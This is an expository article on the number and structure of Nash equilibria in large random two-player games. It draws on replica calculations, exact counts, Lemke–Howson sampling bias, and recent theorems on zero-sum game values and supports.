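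According to Berg, this method takes roughly 2.598ᴺ steps. That is about 29 million for N = 18 and about 8 × 10¹⁴ for N = 36, so doubling the size of the games was not feasible.

The enumerations confirm that the number of equilibria rises with κ. Berg and Weigt call the agreement with their curve "quite good", given the small size of the games, while Berg describes the finite-size effects as pronounced. For independent payoffs, the size of these effects can be calculated from the factor in front of the exponential, which Roberts found to be 1.747 N^(−1/2).

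At N = 18 the mean is therefore about 65 equilibria, whereas the exponential alone would give 159. The apparent growth rate, (ln 65)/18, is 0.232, compared with a limit of 0.282. The table shows how slowly the rate approaches this limit.

| N | Mean number of equilibria | Logarithm of the mean, divided by N |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.10 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.220 |
| 18 | 65 | 0.232 |
| 100 | 3.0 × 10¹¹ | 0.264 |
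| 1,000 | about 10¹²¹ | 0.279 |
| Limit | | 0.282 |

By Jensen's inequality, the average of (ln 𝒩)/N in 18 × 18 games cannot exceed 0.232. Apart from sampling error, the enumeration result at κ = 0 therefore had to be at least 0.05 below the predicted limit, so a shortfall of this size is not evidence against the theory.

Extrapolating from small games is also difficult. Berg plotted the enumerated growth rates at κ = 0 against 1/N, next to the predicted limit. The factor N^(−1/2) lowers the rate by (ln N)/(2N), so the rate does not approach the limit along a straight line. A line through the exact means at N = 10 and N = 18 would reach about 0.25 at infinite N, below the predicted limit.

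The finite-size error should be smaller when the two players have identical payoffs (κ = 1). Roberts's formula for identical Cauchy payoffs has no power of N as a prefactor, and its constant prefactor raises the apparent growth rate at N = 18 by only 0.01. If Gaussian payoffs behave the same way, enumeration comes much closer to the large-N limit at κ = 1 than at κ = 0.

The quenched and annealed predictions are too close to distinguish by enumeration in either case. At N = 18 and κ = 1, the predicted growth rates of 0.358 and 0.362 give numbers of equilibria that differ by 7 per cent. If ln 𝒩 varies by about 1 from game to game, averaging over 100 games leaves an error of about 0.006 in the growth rate, which is larger than the 0.004 difference between the predictions. For independent payoffs, the finite-size correction would not fall to the estimated gap of 0.002 until N reached about 1,500.

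### What a proof would need

The upper bound for typical games is already rigorous at κ = 0. A lower bound is still missing, which would show that almost every large game has exponentially many equilibria at a known rate. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta (2007) faced the same problem for small supports in *Nash Equilibria in Random Games*. They point out that the expected number of equilibria is not enough for their purpose, and that they also need to bound how far the number deviates from its mean.

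Their tool is the second-moment method. If Z is the number of equilibria with supports of a fixed size d, then

probability that Z = 0 ≤ (variance of Z) / (mean of Z)².

Bárány and colleagues bound the variance by counting pairs of possible equilibria. Whether one pair of supports gives an equilibrium affects the chance that another does only if the two pairs have a row or a column in common. When d is fixed and N is large, two randomly chosen supports rarely overlap, so the variance is small compared with the squared mean. For d = 2, they conclude that the probability that a game with Gaussian payoffs has no equilibrium of that size is at most of order 1/ln N.

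The typical equilibria of a large game have supports that grow in proportion to N. Almost any two of these supports share many strategies, and the proof does not control how its constants depend on d. The result also guarantees only that at least one equilibrium exists, not exponentially many.

For the total number 𝒩, the usual second-moment bound is

probability that 𝒩 ≥ ½m ≥ ¼ m² / (mean of 𝒩²).

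This is not enough, because the row and column sums affect both members of a pair of equilibria and, by the estimate above, make the mean of 𝒩² larger than m² by a factor of about e^(0.004N). The bound therefore guarantees only an exponentially small probability. If the replica results are right, typical games do not reach the annealed rate, so a proof would have to aim for the slightly lower quenched rate. It could start by holding the row and column sums fixed, which removes the main source of the excess, but it would still have to control the remaining dependence between equilibria.

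Even if we had a lower bound that held with modest probability, we would need a concentration argument to extend it to almost every game. Standard concentration arguments require that changing a small part of the input has only a limited effect on the result, and the number of equilibria does not have this property. If we replace one row of a with payoffs larger than everything else in the matrix, X will always play that row, Y will play the best reply to it, and a game with billions of equilibria will be left with one. Such rows are extremely unlikely under Gaussian payoffs, so concentration may well hold, but a proof has to account for them.

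No one seems to have published a proof of the typical growth rate. The only result Karelas and colleagues cite on the number of mixed equilibria in random games is McLennan's formula for the mean. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues, 2025) cites McLennan's work and its two-player sequel by McLennan and Berg.

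## What does a typical equilibrium look like?

In a large game with independent payoffs, a typical equilibrium uses about 32 per cent of each player's strategies. It gives both players nearly the same payoff, about 1.78/√N if the individual payoffs have variance one. As the correlation κ increases, the equilibrium payoff rises and each player uses fewer strategies. "Typical" again means drawn uniformly from all equilibria of the game.

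### Why one class of equilibria takes over

Payoff levels where the number of equilibria has a higher growth rate contain exponentially more equilibria than the others, and the same holds for any other bulk quantity. Berg and Weigt conclude that a randomly drawn equilibrium of an infinitely large game has one particular payoff, support fraction and self-overlap with probability one.

Berg and Weigt found that the number of equilibria has a single peak, where both players get the same payoff. Symmetry alone does not guarantee this, because random games that treat X and Y alike could have two equally high peaks, one favouring each player. For κ = 0, the single peak follows from the exact formula: at a given support size, the mean number of equilibria is the product of one factor for X's normalised payoff Λ and an identical factor for Y's, and each factor has only one peak.

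In games of moderate size, the two players' payoffs are only roughly equal. The curvature of the exact formula implies that the players' Λ values vary independently around 0.80, each with a standard deviation of 1.28/√N. They typically differ by about 0.18 at N = 100, which is more than a fifth of the payoff, and by about 2 per cent at N = 10,000.

Berg and Weigt put the accuracy of the annealed method at 3 per cent for the growth rate but only 10 per cent for the order parameters. The shape of the peak also explains this difference. At κ = 0, moving the support fraction δ away from 0.316 lowers the annealed growth rate by only about 2.4δ². If the typical growth rate is 0.002 below the annealed maximum, as estimated earlier, most equilibria of a typical game must have a support fraction whose annealed rate is no more than 0.002 below the peak. Any support fraction within 0.03 of 0.316 meets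 that condition, so the annealed value could be off by 9 per cent.

### Independent payoffs

For κ = 0 we can get the self-overlap and the payoff level from p without returning to the saddle point. By McLennan's theorem, the solutions of the indifference equations are spread evenly over all directions. Whether any unused strategy gives a higher payoff depends on Λ but not on the solution's direction. The weights at an equilibrium with support size k therefore behave like the absolute values of k standard normal numbers, multiplied by a common scale s.

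The average size of a standard normal number is √(2/π) and its mean square is 1. The total weight must be N, so

pN · s√(2/π) = N,  which gives  s = (1/p)√(π/2) ≈ 3.97.

The self-overlap and the payoff level follow:

q = ps² = π/(2p) ≈ 4.97,

ν = Λ√q = √(2/π) · √(π/(2p)) = 1/√p ≈ 1.78.

With payoffs of variance one and probabilities that sum to one, the equilibrium payoff is ν/√N. At N = 100 this is 0.18, while individual payoffs vary by about 1 in either direction. The equilibrium payoff is small because each player averages over many cells of the table, so high and low payoffs mostly cancel.

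In a typical equilibrium of a 100 × 100 game, each player uses about 32 strategies, with an average probability of 3.2 per cent. These probabilities vary widely, with the largest usually around 9 per cent and about one in sixteen below a tenth of the average. The sum of their squares is q/N ≈ 0.05, the same as for a player who uses 20 strategies with equal probability.

The payoffs of the unused strategies follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation √q ≈ 2.23, cut off above at ν. Their average is −0.82, which is 2.6 below the payoff of the used strategies. Most deviations from a typical equilibrium therefore reduce a player's payoff substantially.

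### From opposed to common interests

The table extends these results to other correlations. The values come from the annealed formula, so for a typical game they could be off by up to 10 per cent, except at κ = −1, where the annealed and replica calculations agree.

| κ | Payoff level ν | Support fraction p | Self-overlap q | Evenly mixed fraction with the same q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.500 | 3.14 | 0.318 |
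| −0.5 | 1.15 | 0.359 | 4.50 | 0.222 |
| 0 | 1.78 | 0.316 | 4.97 | 0.201 |
| 0.5 | 2.09 | 0.302 | 5.07 | 0.197 |
| 1 | 2.28 | 0.295 | 5.09 | 0.196 |

Berg explains all three trends in the same way. As κ increases, a pair of strategies that is good for X is more likely to be good for Y too. The players concentrate on these mutually beneficial pairs, so they earn more, use fewer strategies and put more weight on the ones they use.

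This explanation fits negative κ better than positive κ. The support fraction falls by more than a third between κ = −1 and κ = 0, but by only about 6 per cent between κ = 0 and κ = 1. Over that second range q hardly changes, yet the payoff rises by 28 per cent. With positive κ, the players gain mostly by using better combinations of strategies rather than fewer strategies.

Roberts provides a check on the right-hand end that is independent of the annealed calculation. He plotted 200 randomly chosen equilibria of 100 × 100 games with identical Cauchy payoffs, and they cluster around a support fraction of 0.29. Within the cluster, equilibria with higher payoffs tend to have smaller supports.

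*Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* (Zhou, 2026) proves that at the left-hand end, in a large zero-sum game, about half the strategies have positive probability and the squared probabilities sum to about π/N, which is q = π in the units used here. Zhou distinguishes between using a strategy and using it heavily. About N/2 strategies are in use, but an even mixture with the same sum of squares would contain only about N/π.

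Zhou also proves that the positive weights in a zero-sum game follow half of a bell curve, with its peak at zero. The annealed formula gives the same distribution at κ = −1, and at κ = 0 it gives the half bell curve derived above. At other correlations, the positive weights follow a bell curve cut off at zero but centred away from it, at cΛ times the curve's width, where c is the variable introduced with the formula for correlated payoffs. At κ = −0.5 the centre is a quarter of a width below zero, so small weights are even more common. At κ = 1 the centre is about a third of a width above zero, and the most common weight is 1.3 instead of 0.

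This is because feedback between the players favours substantial weights over tiny ones when their interests are aligned. Berg's replica calculation gives a more complicated distribution, because it averages over curves that differ from one strategy to the next.

### How different are two equilibria of the same game?

The mutual overlap q₀ is 1 if the weights in two equilibria are unrelated and q if the equilibria are identical. The ratio q₀/q is the cosine of the angle between the two strategy vectors.

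At κ = −1 there is only one equilibrium, and q₀ = q = π. As κ increases from −1, q₀ rises at first, but only because the strategy vectors become longer. The ratio q₀/q falls over the whole range from κ = −1 to κ = 1, so the equilibria move apart as the players' interests align. At κ = 1 Berg finds q₀ = 1.21. With the annealed value of q, this gives an angle of about 76 degrees between two equilibrium strategies, while strategies with unrelated weights would be about 79 degrees apart.

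Berg also calculated w, the fraction of strategies that a player uses in both of two randomly drawn equilibria. It is always higher than p², the value it would have if the supports were independent random sets. For κ = 0, expanding Berg's formula for small q₀/q gives w ≈ 0.12, compared with p² ≈ 0.10. In a 100 × 100 game, two equilibria therefore share about twelve of a player's strategies, compared with about ten if the supports were independent.

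Berg takes the excess as a sign that players focus on mutually beneficial pairs. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the excess also exists at κ = 0, where a pair that is good for X is no more likely than any other to be good for Y. There it comes mainly from differences between whole strategies, since rows with a higher average payoff over all columns appear in more equilibria. In a calculation that holds the row averages fixed, as the estimate of the gap between the two growth rates does, a row whose average payoff is one standard deviation above the mean is in the support of roughly 44 per cent of equilibria, compared with 19 per cent for a row one standard deviation below.

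The equilibria of a game with common interests are therefore far apart but not independent. From one equilibrium, we can infer a little about which strategies appear in the others, but almost nothing about the weights of those strategies.

### Equilibria with very high payoffs

The curve S_κ(ν) also describes equilibria that are far from typical. When κ is close to −1, the curve rises to its peak and then falls to zero at a finite payoff level, beyond which there are no longer exponentially many equilibria. This level rises with κ and diverges at a threshold κ_c. Berg and Weigt's annealed calculation gives κ_c ≈ −0.59, and Berg's replica calculation gives −0.58. Above the threshold, the growth rate stays positive however high the payoff, but both it and the support fraction approach zero as the payoff increases.

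For independent payoffs, the annealed calculation gives approximately these values:

| Payoff level ν of both players | Growth rate | Support fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.78 (typical) | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

A growth rate of 0.10 still means thousands of equilibria at N = 100, but they are a negligible share of the total. Going by the growth rates alone, at N = 100 about one equilibrium in ten thousand has a payoff level near 5, and about one in 60 million has a level near 10. These shares shrink exponentially as N grows.

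"Arbitrarily high" applies only on this scale, because we fix ν before letting N grow. In a game whose entries have variance one, the payoff is ν/√N, which still tends to zero. Pure equilibria have much higher payoffs, on a scale that this calculation does not cover.

According to Berg, when κ is large enough, players can pick a few pairs of strategies that give both of them high payoffs and play those with high probability. Berg and Weigt support this with the extreme case of pure equilibria. That comparison works for positive κ, but pure equilibria become vanishingly rare in large games when κ is negative. Between −0.59 and 0, the high-payoff equilibria must therefore mix a small but non-zero fraction of all strategies. The threshold is harder to locate than the peak because it depends on the sign of a growth rate very close to zero. The agreement between −0.59 and −0.58 does not guarantee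 that the second decimal is correct.

### Testing the predictions at N = 50

Berg checked q₀ and w by enumeration at N = 18. Berg and Weigt tested the payoff and the support fraction in larger games by looking for a single equilibrium in each of 200 games with N = 50, and found good agreement with the annealed curves. Berg later compared equilibria found the same way with the replica calculation, also testing the self-overlap, and reported good agreement apart from some finite-size effects.

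The test works only if the equilibria found are typical. Berg and Weigt used an iterated version of the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which they say locates "a single but typical" equilibrium, but they give no argument for this claim. At κ = 0 a 50 × 50 game has about 320,000 equilibria on average, so the algorithm could favour atypical ones.

The basic algorithm follows the paths that von Stengel used to pair off equilibria. It drops the requirement on one chosen strategy and walks from the artificial equilibrium to the other end of the path. Von Stengel's *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (2002) interprets the walk in economic terms. If the chosen strategy is a row, X receives a subsidy for playing it, just large enough to make it a best reply. The strategies and the subsidy then change together until the subsidy or the row's probability reaches zero. At that point nobody needs a subsidy,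 so the players are at a real equilibrium.

This basic version does not sample equilibria fairly. There are only 2N strategies to drop, so it can reach at most 100 equilibria of a 50 × 50 game. The two ends of a path have opposite indices, so this version never reaches the equilibria with index −1, which make up almost half of the total.

The walk also favours pure equilibria. Suppose we drop row i, and Y's best reply to that row is column j. If row i is also X's best reply to column j, the walk stops after two steps at a pure equilibrium. With independent payoffs this happens with probability 1/N, or 2 per cent at N = 50, even though on average only one of the 320,000 equilibria in such a game is pure.

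Experiments show the same bias. *An Experimental Analysis of Lemke-Howson Algorithm* (Codenotti, De Rossi and Pagan, 2008) reports runs of the basic algorithm on about 7.5 million games with 20 strategies per player and independent, uniformly distributed payoffs. The most common run length was two steps, and few of the equilibria had large supports. In games with a correlation of −0.7, where pure equilibria are rare, the algorithm found equilibria with larger supports.

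Iterating the algorithm removes much of the problem in principle. After reaching an equilibrium, it can drop a different strategy and follow a new path from there. *Enumerating the Nash equilibria of rank 1-games* (2007) contains a small example with three equilibria, where the four possible starts from the artificial equilibrium lead to only two of them. A second path from one of those two reaches the third.

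Each equilibrium has 2N paths leading out of it, one for each strategy that can be dropped, and every path can be followed in either direction. If we choose the dropped strategy at random each time, moving from one equilibrium to another is as likely as moving back. In the long run, this search visits each reachable equilibrium equally often.

This argument has two gaps. The search may be unable to reach some equilibria, since von Stengel notes that the paths for all the dropped strategies together can still form a disconnected network. And with 320,000 equilibria to visit, the search may take a very long time to reach its long-run behavior. Berg does not report how many paths each search followed or how the strategies to drop were chosen.

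The good agreement is some evidence that the searches went on long enough. A pure equilibrium at N = 50 has a payoff level of about 16, so even four of them among 200 games would raise the average payoff at κ = 0 by about 0.3. But this reasoning is circular, because it relies on the theory to check the algorithm that was supposed to test it. For κ = 0, the exact formula settles the question without any search. At other correlations, the N = 50 results show that the predicted equilibria exist and that this algorithm tends to find them, but not that they are the most numerous.

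### Most numerous or most likely to be played?

Even a perfectly uniform sample would describe only the set of equilibria, not how people play. In the N × N identity game, for example, the most common equilibria mix about half of the strategies and give each player a payoff of about 2/N. At N = 10, 252 equilibria use five strategies each and give a payoff of 1/5, while only ten are pure and give a payoff of 1. Both players prefer any of the pure equilibria, and would surely agree on one if they could talk beforehand.

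Players of a random game may likewise be drawn to atypical equilibria. Berg remarks that the rare equilibria with high payoffs may be relevant if players are free to choose among equilibria. Players may also prefer simple strategies, or settle on whichever equilibrium they find first. Bárány and colleagues proved that when payoffs are independent, a large game almost always has an equilibrium in which each player mixes just two strategies. Players who tried small supports first would usually stop there and never find an equilibrium that uses a third of their strategies.

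## What happens when the players' interests are exactly opposed?

A random zero-sum game, in which b = −a, has exactly one equilibrium. Because we know this number in advance, zero-sum games are the best test of the physicists' methods. Mathematicians have also proved much of what those methods predict about the equilibrium.

### Why there is only one

Suppose (x, y) is an equilibrium in which X gets v. Y has no better reply to x than y, so x guarantees X at least v whatever Y does. In the same way, y limits X to at most v. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which says that every zero-sum game has such a pair of strategies. The payoff v is called the value of the game.

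Suppose (x′, y′) is a second equilibrium, with payoff v′. Strategy x guarantees at least v against y′, and x′ is a best reply to y′, so v′ is at least v. Swapping the two equilibria shows that v is at least v′, so the payoffs are equal. Both x and x′ then guarantee v, and so does every mixture of them. If x and x′ were different, each of these mixtures would form an equilibrium with y, and the game would have infinitely many equilibria. A nondegenerate game has only finitely many, so x = x′, and likewise y = y′.

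Payoffs of ±1 can produce ties, but Zhou proved that even then the probability of a second equilibrium falls exponentially with N.

The equilibrium is also easy to compute. X wants the largest v for which some mixed strategy satisfies

Σᵢ xᵢ aᵢⱼ ≥ v  for every column j.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves for hundreds of strategies.

### Berg and Engel's calculation

Berg and Engel considered the fraction of X's mixed strategies that guarantee a payoff of at least ν, instead of using the counting integral. As ν rises, the region these strategies fill shrinks, and it becomes a single point when ν reaches the value of the game. The fraction is exponentially small in N, so they averaged its logarithm with the replica method and looked for the ν at which the logarithm goes to minus infinity.

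This approach needs no determinant. The replica-symmetric assumption is also better justified here than in other games. Any mixture of two strategies that guarantee ν also guarantees ν, so the set of such strategies is convex and cannot split into separate clusters.

When both players have N strategies, Berg and Engel found that the game's value is zero and the support fraction p is one half. The positive weights follow half of a bell curve, so the relation q = π/(2p) from the case of independent payoffs also holds and gives q = π.

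The annealed formula gives the same p and q at κ = −1, along with a growth rate of zero. This agreement is a good test of how the formula treats supports and weights, but not of the difference between annealed and quenched averages, which are equal here because every game has exactly one equilibrium.

Each row in the unused half would do well against many of Y's strategies, but not against the one Y plays at equilibrium. A row is dominated if some mixture of other rows has at least as high a payoff against every column. Berg and Engel note that large random games have no dominated rows, because a mixture of many rows has payoffs close to zero against every column and so cannot match the best entries of a single row.

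### The disadvantage of having fewer strategies

Suppose X has N rows and Y has M columns. Extra columns can only help Y, so X's payoff falls as M grows. In Berg and Engel's equations, a row that X is not using has a Gaussian payoff against y, with a standard deviation equal to the length |y| of Y's strategy vector. If that payoff is above v, X starts to use the row, and Y shifts weight against it until its payoff is exactly v. X's support therefore leaves out a fraction Φ(v/|y|) of the rows, which is less than half if v is negative.

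So the player with fewer strategies uses a larger fraction of them. The table gives solutions of these equations for N = 100, with payoffs of variance one. The last column comes from an exact formula explained below.

| Columns available to Y | Value of the game to X | Strategies used by each player | Probability that the value is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 110 | −0.010 | 52 | 0.24 |
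| 200 | −0.066 | 66 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 400 | −0.115 | 78 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Berg and Engel checked their curves for the value and the support fraction against linear-programming solutions with N = 200, averaging over 200 payoff matrices at each ratio, and found very good agreement.

### Who has the advantage?

Thomas Cover found the exact probability that the value is positive in 1966, using a geometric argument that Cosson and Massoulié trace back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. X can guarantee a positive payoff if some vector x satisfies N + M conditions: its N components are positive, and its payoff against each of the M columns is positive. Each condition places x on one side of a plane through the origin in N-dimensional space. Planes in general position cut that space into

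2 Σₖ C(N + M − 1, k)  regions, with k running from 0 to N − 1.

Reversing the signs of all the payoffs in one row or one column swaps the two sides of one plane. If the payoff distribution is symmetric about zero, the game with reversed signs is just as likely as the original. All 2^(N+M) choices of sides are therefore equally likely to be the required one, and the value is positive exactly when the required choice is one of the regions. Hence

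P(value > 0) = 2^(1−N−M) Σₖ C(N + M − 1, k).

This is the probability of getting at most N − 1 heads in N + M − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The result holds for any symmetric continuous distribution, with or without a finite variance. If M/N stays fixed at any number other than 1, the player with more strategies almost certainly has the advantage when the game is large. Cosson and Massoulié compare this sudden change at M = N to a phase transition. The outcome stays uncertain only if M and N differ by no more than about √N.

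### How large is the advantage?

In an N × N game the value is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its typical size was an open question for decades. In 1987, Faris and Maier conjectured from simulations in *The Value of a Random Game* that the value's standard deviation is proportional to 1/N. They called the difference between this and the result of playing at random "the advantage of rationality". Suppose X plays all rows of a 100 × 100 game with equal probability. The average payoff in each column has a standard deviation of 0.1, so an opponent who picks the worst column for X holds X to about −0.25. If both players play optimally, X receives the value of the game on average, which is usually within 0.03 of zero.

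Cosson and Massoulié proved the conjecture for Gaussian payoffs in January 2026. Half of the proof is a short argument for the lower bound on the standard deviation of the value. The average of all N² payoffs has a standard deviation of 1/N and is independent of the payoffs' deviations from it. Adding a constant to every payoff raises the value by that constant, so the value is the average plus an independent term, and its standard deviation is at least 1/N.

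To show that it is not much larger, they used an inequality proved by Yehoram Gordon in 1985, which compares the payoff Σᵢⱼ xᵢ aᵢⱼ yⱼ with the simpler expression

|y| Σᵢ gᵢ xᵢ + |x| Σⱼ hⱼ yⱼ,

where the gᵢ and hⱼ are independent standard normal numbers. N + M random numbers thus take the place of NM. The probability that the value of the real game lies above a given level is at most twice the corresponding probability for the simplified game, and the same is true below any level.

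In the simplified game, X favours rows with a high g and Y favours columns with a low h. The result is of order

(|g⁺| − |h⁻|)/N,

where |g⁺| is the length of the vector of positive gᵢ and |h⁻| that of the negative hⱼ. These lengths are close to √(N/2) and √(M/2), and they fluctuate by an amount of order one however large the game is. When M = N, the large parts cancel and a value of order 1/N remains. When M = N + λ√N, the large parts differ by an amount proportional to λ, which shifts the value by about λ/N. That is comparable to its random variation, in agreement with Cover's formula.

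The constants in their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than 200, so the theorem establishes only the scale. But if we solve the simplified game for a fixed ratio M/N, its optimal strategies satisfy the same equations that Berg and Engel obtained with replicas. The comparison should therefore also prove Berg and Engel's curve for the value, although Cosson and Massoulié did not do this.

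### How many strategies are used?

Harold Kuhn and Richard Quandt experimented with large random games as early as 1963. Faris and Maier write in *Confirmation in Experimental Mathematics* that the two groups independently reached similar conjectures about optimal strategies. In Faris and Maier's simulations, about half of the strategies went unused.

Jonasson (2004) proved in *On the Optimal Strategy in a Random Game* that, for Gaussian payoffs, the mean support size divided by N tends to one half, and that the support almost always contains between 0.1N and 0.9N strategies when N is large.

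Such limits follow from a short count, part of which Cosson and Massoulié borrow from Jonasson. Choose k rows and k columns. The indifference equations give Y all-positive probabilities with probability 2^(1−k). If X's payoff v in this block is positive, each of the N − k unused columns must give X at least v, which happens less than half the time. If v is negative, each unused row must give X at most v, which also happens less than half the time. The block therefore holds the equilibrium with probability at most 2^(1−k) · 2^(k−N) = 2^(1−N), whatever its size. There are C(N, k)² blocks of size k. When k is below 0.11N or above 0.89N, that number is exponentially smaller than 2ᴺ, so an equilibrium of that size is exponentially unlikely.

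The fraction is one half because the value is small. Any row could have been the last one added to the game, so the average fraction of unused rows equals the average of Φ(v/|y|). The length |y| is at least 1/√N and v is of order 1/N, so v/|y| tends to zero and the average tends to Φ(0) = ½. Jonasson had already pointed out that a value of order 1/N would force the support fraction arbitrarily close to one half, and Cosson and Massoulié proved that the value is of that order.

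### An exact solution for Cauchy payoffs

With Cauchy payoffs, Roberts found the whole distribution for games of any size. The probability that the equilibrium has support size k and a payoff between s and t is

C(N, k) C(M, k) · k ∫ F(λ)^(N−1) F(−λ)^(M−1) f(λ) dλ,

with the integral running from s to t. Here k appears only in front of the integral and λ only inside it, so the support size and the payoff are independent. Knowing how many strategies the players use gives no information about who is winning.

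The proof finds the distribution of payoffs among fully mixed k × k blocks. Adding an unused row to a block with payoff λ multiplies the probability that its equilibrium remains an equilibrium by F(λ). Because the equilibrium is unique, the probabilities of all support sizes sum to one in every larger game. These sums fix the average of every power of F(λ) over the unknown distribution, and so determine the distribution.

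According to the formula, the value has the same distribution as the N-th smallest of N + M − 1 numbers drawn independently from a Cauchy distribution, or their median if M = N. The N-th smallest is positive exactly when at most N − 1 of the numbers are negative, so Cover's coin-tossing formula again gives the probability that the value is positive. The support size has the same distribution as the size of the overlap between two random sets, one of N and one of M objects, drawn from the same N + M − 1 objects. For a square game, the variance of the support size is close to N/8.

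That is half the variance that would result if X tossed a coin for each row. Coin tosses would give support size k with a probability proportional to C(N, k). In the game, X's k rows must be paired with k of Y's columns, which adds a second factor of C(N, k). The probability is then proportional to C(N, k)², and squaring a bell curve halves its variance.

On average, X uses about M/(N + M) of the rows. With 100 rows, this means 67 strategies against 200 columns and 80 against 400, compared with 66 and 78 for Gaussian payoffs. Roberts solved Berg and Engel's equations numerically over the whole range of ratios and found that the Gaussian fraction is never more than about 3 per cent below the Cauchy one. The supports thus hardly depend on whether the payoffs have a finite variance, but the size of the value does. It is of order 1/√N in a square Cauchy game because mixing does not average out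 heavy-tailed payoffs.

### Which predictions are now theorems?

When both players have the same number of strategies, Zhou's computer-checked proof of November 2026 confirms all of Berg and Engel's main predictions, including a game value of zero. The proof holds for any fixed symmetric payoff distribution with finite variance, and it gives the constants that the replica calculation left out. For payoffs of variance one, the value is approximately normal with standard deviation π/(2N), or 1.57/N, and the support size has standard deviation √(N/8), or 0.354√N. Simulations in 1987 had given 1.6/N and 0.35√N.

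Zhou's argument uses two probabilities: F, that a new row would pay X no more than v, and G, that a new column would pay X no less than v. In a large square game with support size k, the two quantities

(k + NF − N)/√N  and  (k + NG − N)/√N

behave like independent normal numbers with variance ¼. Since F + G is almost exactly 1, their sum determines the support size. Their difference determines the value. The sum and difference of two such numbers are independent, so the independence that Roberts found for Cauchy payoffs also holds here in the limit.

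The claim that only the first two moments matter assumes that the payoff distribution stays fixed as N grows. It can fail if rare payoffs become more extreme in larger games. In an example from Zhou, each payoff is N or −N with probability 1/(2N²) each, and zero otherwise. The variance is one for every N, but almost every large game has a row and a column of all zeros, so its value is exactly zero.

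When the players have unequal numbers of strategies, Zhou's theorem covers differences of order √N. Its predictions for the value and the supports match the slopes of Berg and Engel's curves at M = N. The theorem does not cover a fixed ratio such as M = 2N, where the evidence for the replica curve for the supports still comes from simulation.

These theorems also don't cover Berg and Engel's results for correlated payoffs. Berg and Engel let any two payoffs in the same row have a correlation of c/N. This correlation is tiny for any pair, but it multiplies the variance of a row's total payoff by 1 + c. When c is positive, some rows are good for X against almost anything Y does. X concentrates on those rows, uses fewer strategies and wins on average, even though both players have the same number of strategies to choose from.

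## How many equilibria use only one strategy per player?

On average, a random game has exactly one pure equilibrium if the players' payoffs are independent, and about N/2 if their payoffs are identical. If their interests are opposed, a large game almost never has one. Counting pure equilibria takes only elementary probability, so we can use it to check the effect of κ without replicas or saddle points.

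Row i and column j form a pure equilibrium if aᵢⱼ is the largest entry in column j of a and bᵢⱼ is the largest entry in row i of b. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, so the mean number of pure equilibria is the same for every continuous payoff distribution. Roberts notes that this is not true for equilibria with larger supports.

### Three exact counts

Each cell of an N × N table shares its column with N − 1 other cells and its row with another N − 1.

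If the players' payoffs are identical, the cell is an equilibrium when its payoff is the largest of the 2N − 1 payoffs in its row and column. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability is 1/(2N − 1). For independent payoffs, the probability is 1/N², as found earlier.

For a cell to be an equilibrium in a zero-sum game, X's payoff there must be the highest in its column and the lowest in its row. It therefore ranks in the middle of the 2N − 1 payoffs in that row and column. Of the (2N − 1)! possible rankings, ((N − 1)!)² meet both conditions. Multiplying each probability by N², the number of cells, gives the mean number of pure equilibria.

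| Payoffs | Mean number of pure equilibria | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed (κ = −1) | (N!)²/(2N − 1)! | 0.00011 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁷ |
| Independent (κ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identical (κ = 1) | N²/(2N − 1) | 5.26 | 50.3 |

Roberts credits the zero-sum formula to A. J. Goldman, who published it in 1957. A random zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, so the mean number of pure equilibria is also the probability that this equilibrium is pure. For N = 10 this happens in about one game in 9,200, and each extra strategy per player makes it roughly four times rarer.

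### Gaussian payoffs with any correlation

For other values of κ, Berg and Weigt write the mean as an integral. With payoffs of variance one and joint density p(a, b), it is

N² ∫∫ p(a, b) Φ(a)ᴺ⁻¹ Φ(b)ᴺ⁻¹ da db.

The two powers are the probabilities that a exceeds the other entries in its column and that b exceeds the other entries in its row. For N = 2, the integral equals 1 + (2/π) arcsin(κ/2). This gives 2/3, 1 and 4/3 at κ = −1, 0 and 1, which match the exact counts.

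Berg and Weigt found that for large N the mean grows like N^(2κ/(1+κ)). We can derive this exponent from X's best replies. Each column contains one, so there are N candidate equilibria. The largest of N Gaussian payoffs is about t = √(2 ln N), because the probability that a single payoff exceeds t is roughly exp(−t²/2) = 1/N.

In such a cell, Y's payoff is Gaussian with mean κt and variance 1 − κ². To be the best in its row, it must also reach about t. It therefore has to lie (1 − κ)t above its mean, which has a probability of roughly

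exp{ −(1 − κ)²t² / (2(1 − κ²)) } = N^(−(1−κ)/(1+κ)).

Multiplying by the N candidates gives N^(2κ/(1+κ)).

The exponent is 0 at κ = 0 and 1 at κ = 1, which matches the exact means of 1 and about N/2. As κ approaches −1, the exponent goes to minus infinity, which is consistent with the zero-sum mean falling exponentially, faster than any power of N. The table also gives numerical values of the integral at N = 10.

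| κ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 2κ/(1 + κ) | −∞ | −2 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Mean number at N = 10 | 0.0001 | 0.18 | 1 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

The number of pure equilibria thus rises with κ, like the total number of equilibria. But it grows only as a power of N, so it contributes nothing to the growth rate S.

Berg and Weigt compared the integral with simulations at N = 25, 50 and 100, averaging over 1,000 games. The integral is exact for every N, so the simulations only check the arithmetic. They are uninformative for strongly negative κ. At κ = −0.5 and N = 100, the mean number of pure equilibria per game is about 0.005, so 1,000 games contain only about five.

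The power law itself is accurate only for much larger games. At κ = 0.5, the integral gives means of about 4.4, 6.7 and 10.2 at the three sizes. A line through their logarithms has a slope of 0.61, compared with a limit of 0.67. The difference comes from a factor of (ln N)^(−κ/(1+κ)), which the rough derivation above leaves out.

### Does a typical game have the average number?

Berg and Weigt state that, except at κ = 0, the number of pure equilibria is self-averaging, meaning that its fluctuations from game to game become small relative to its mean. This is correct for positive κ but not for negative κ.

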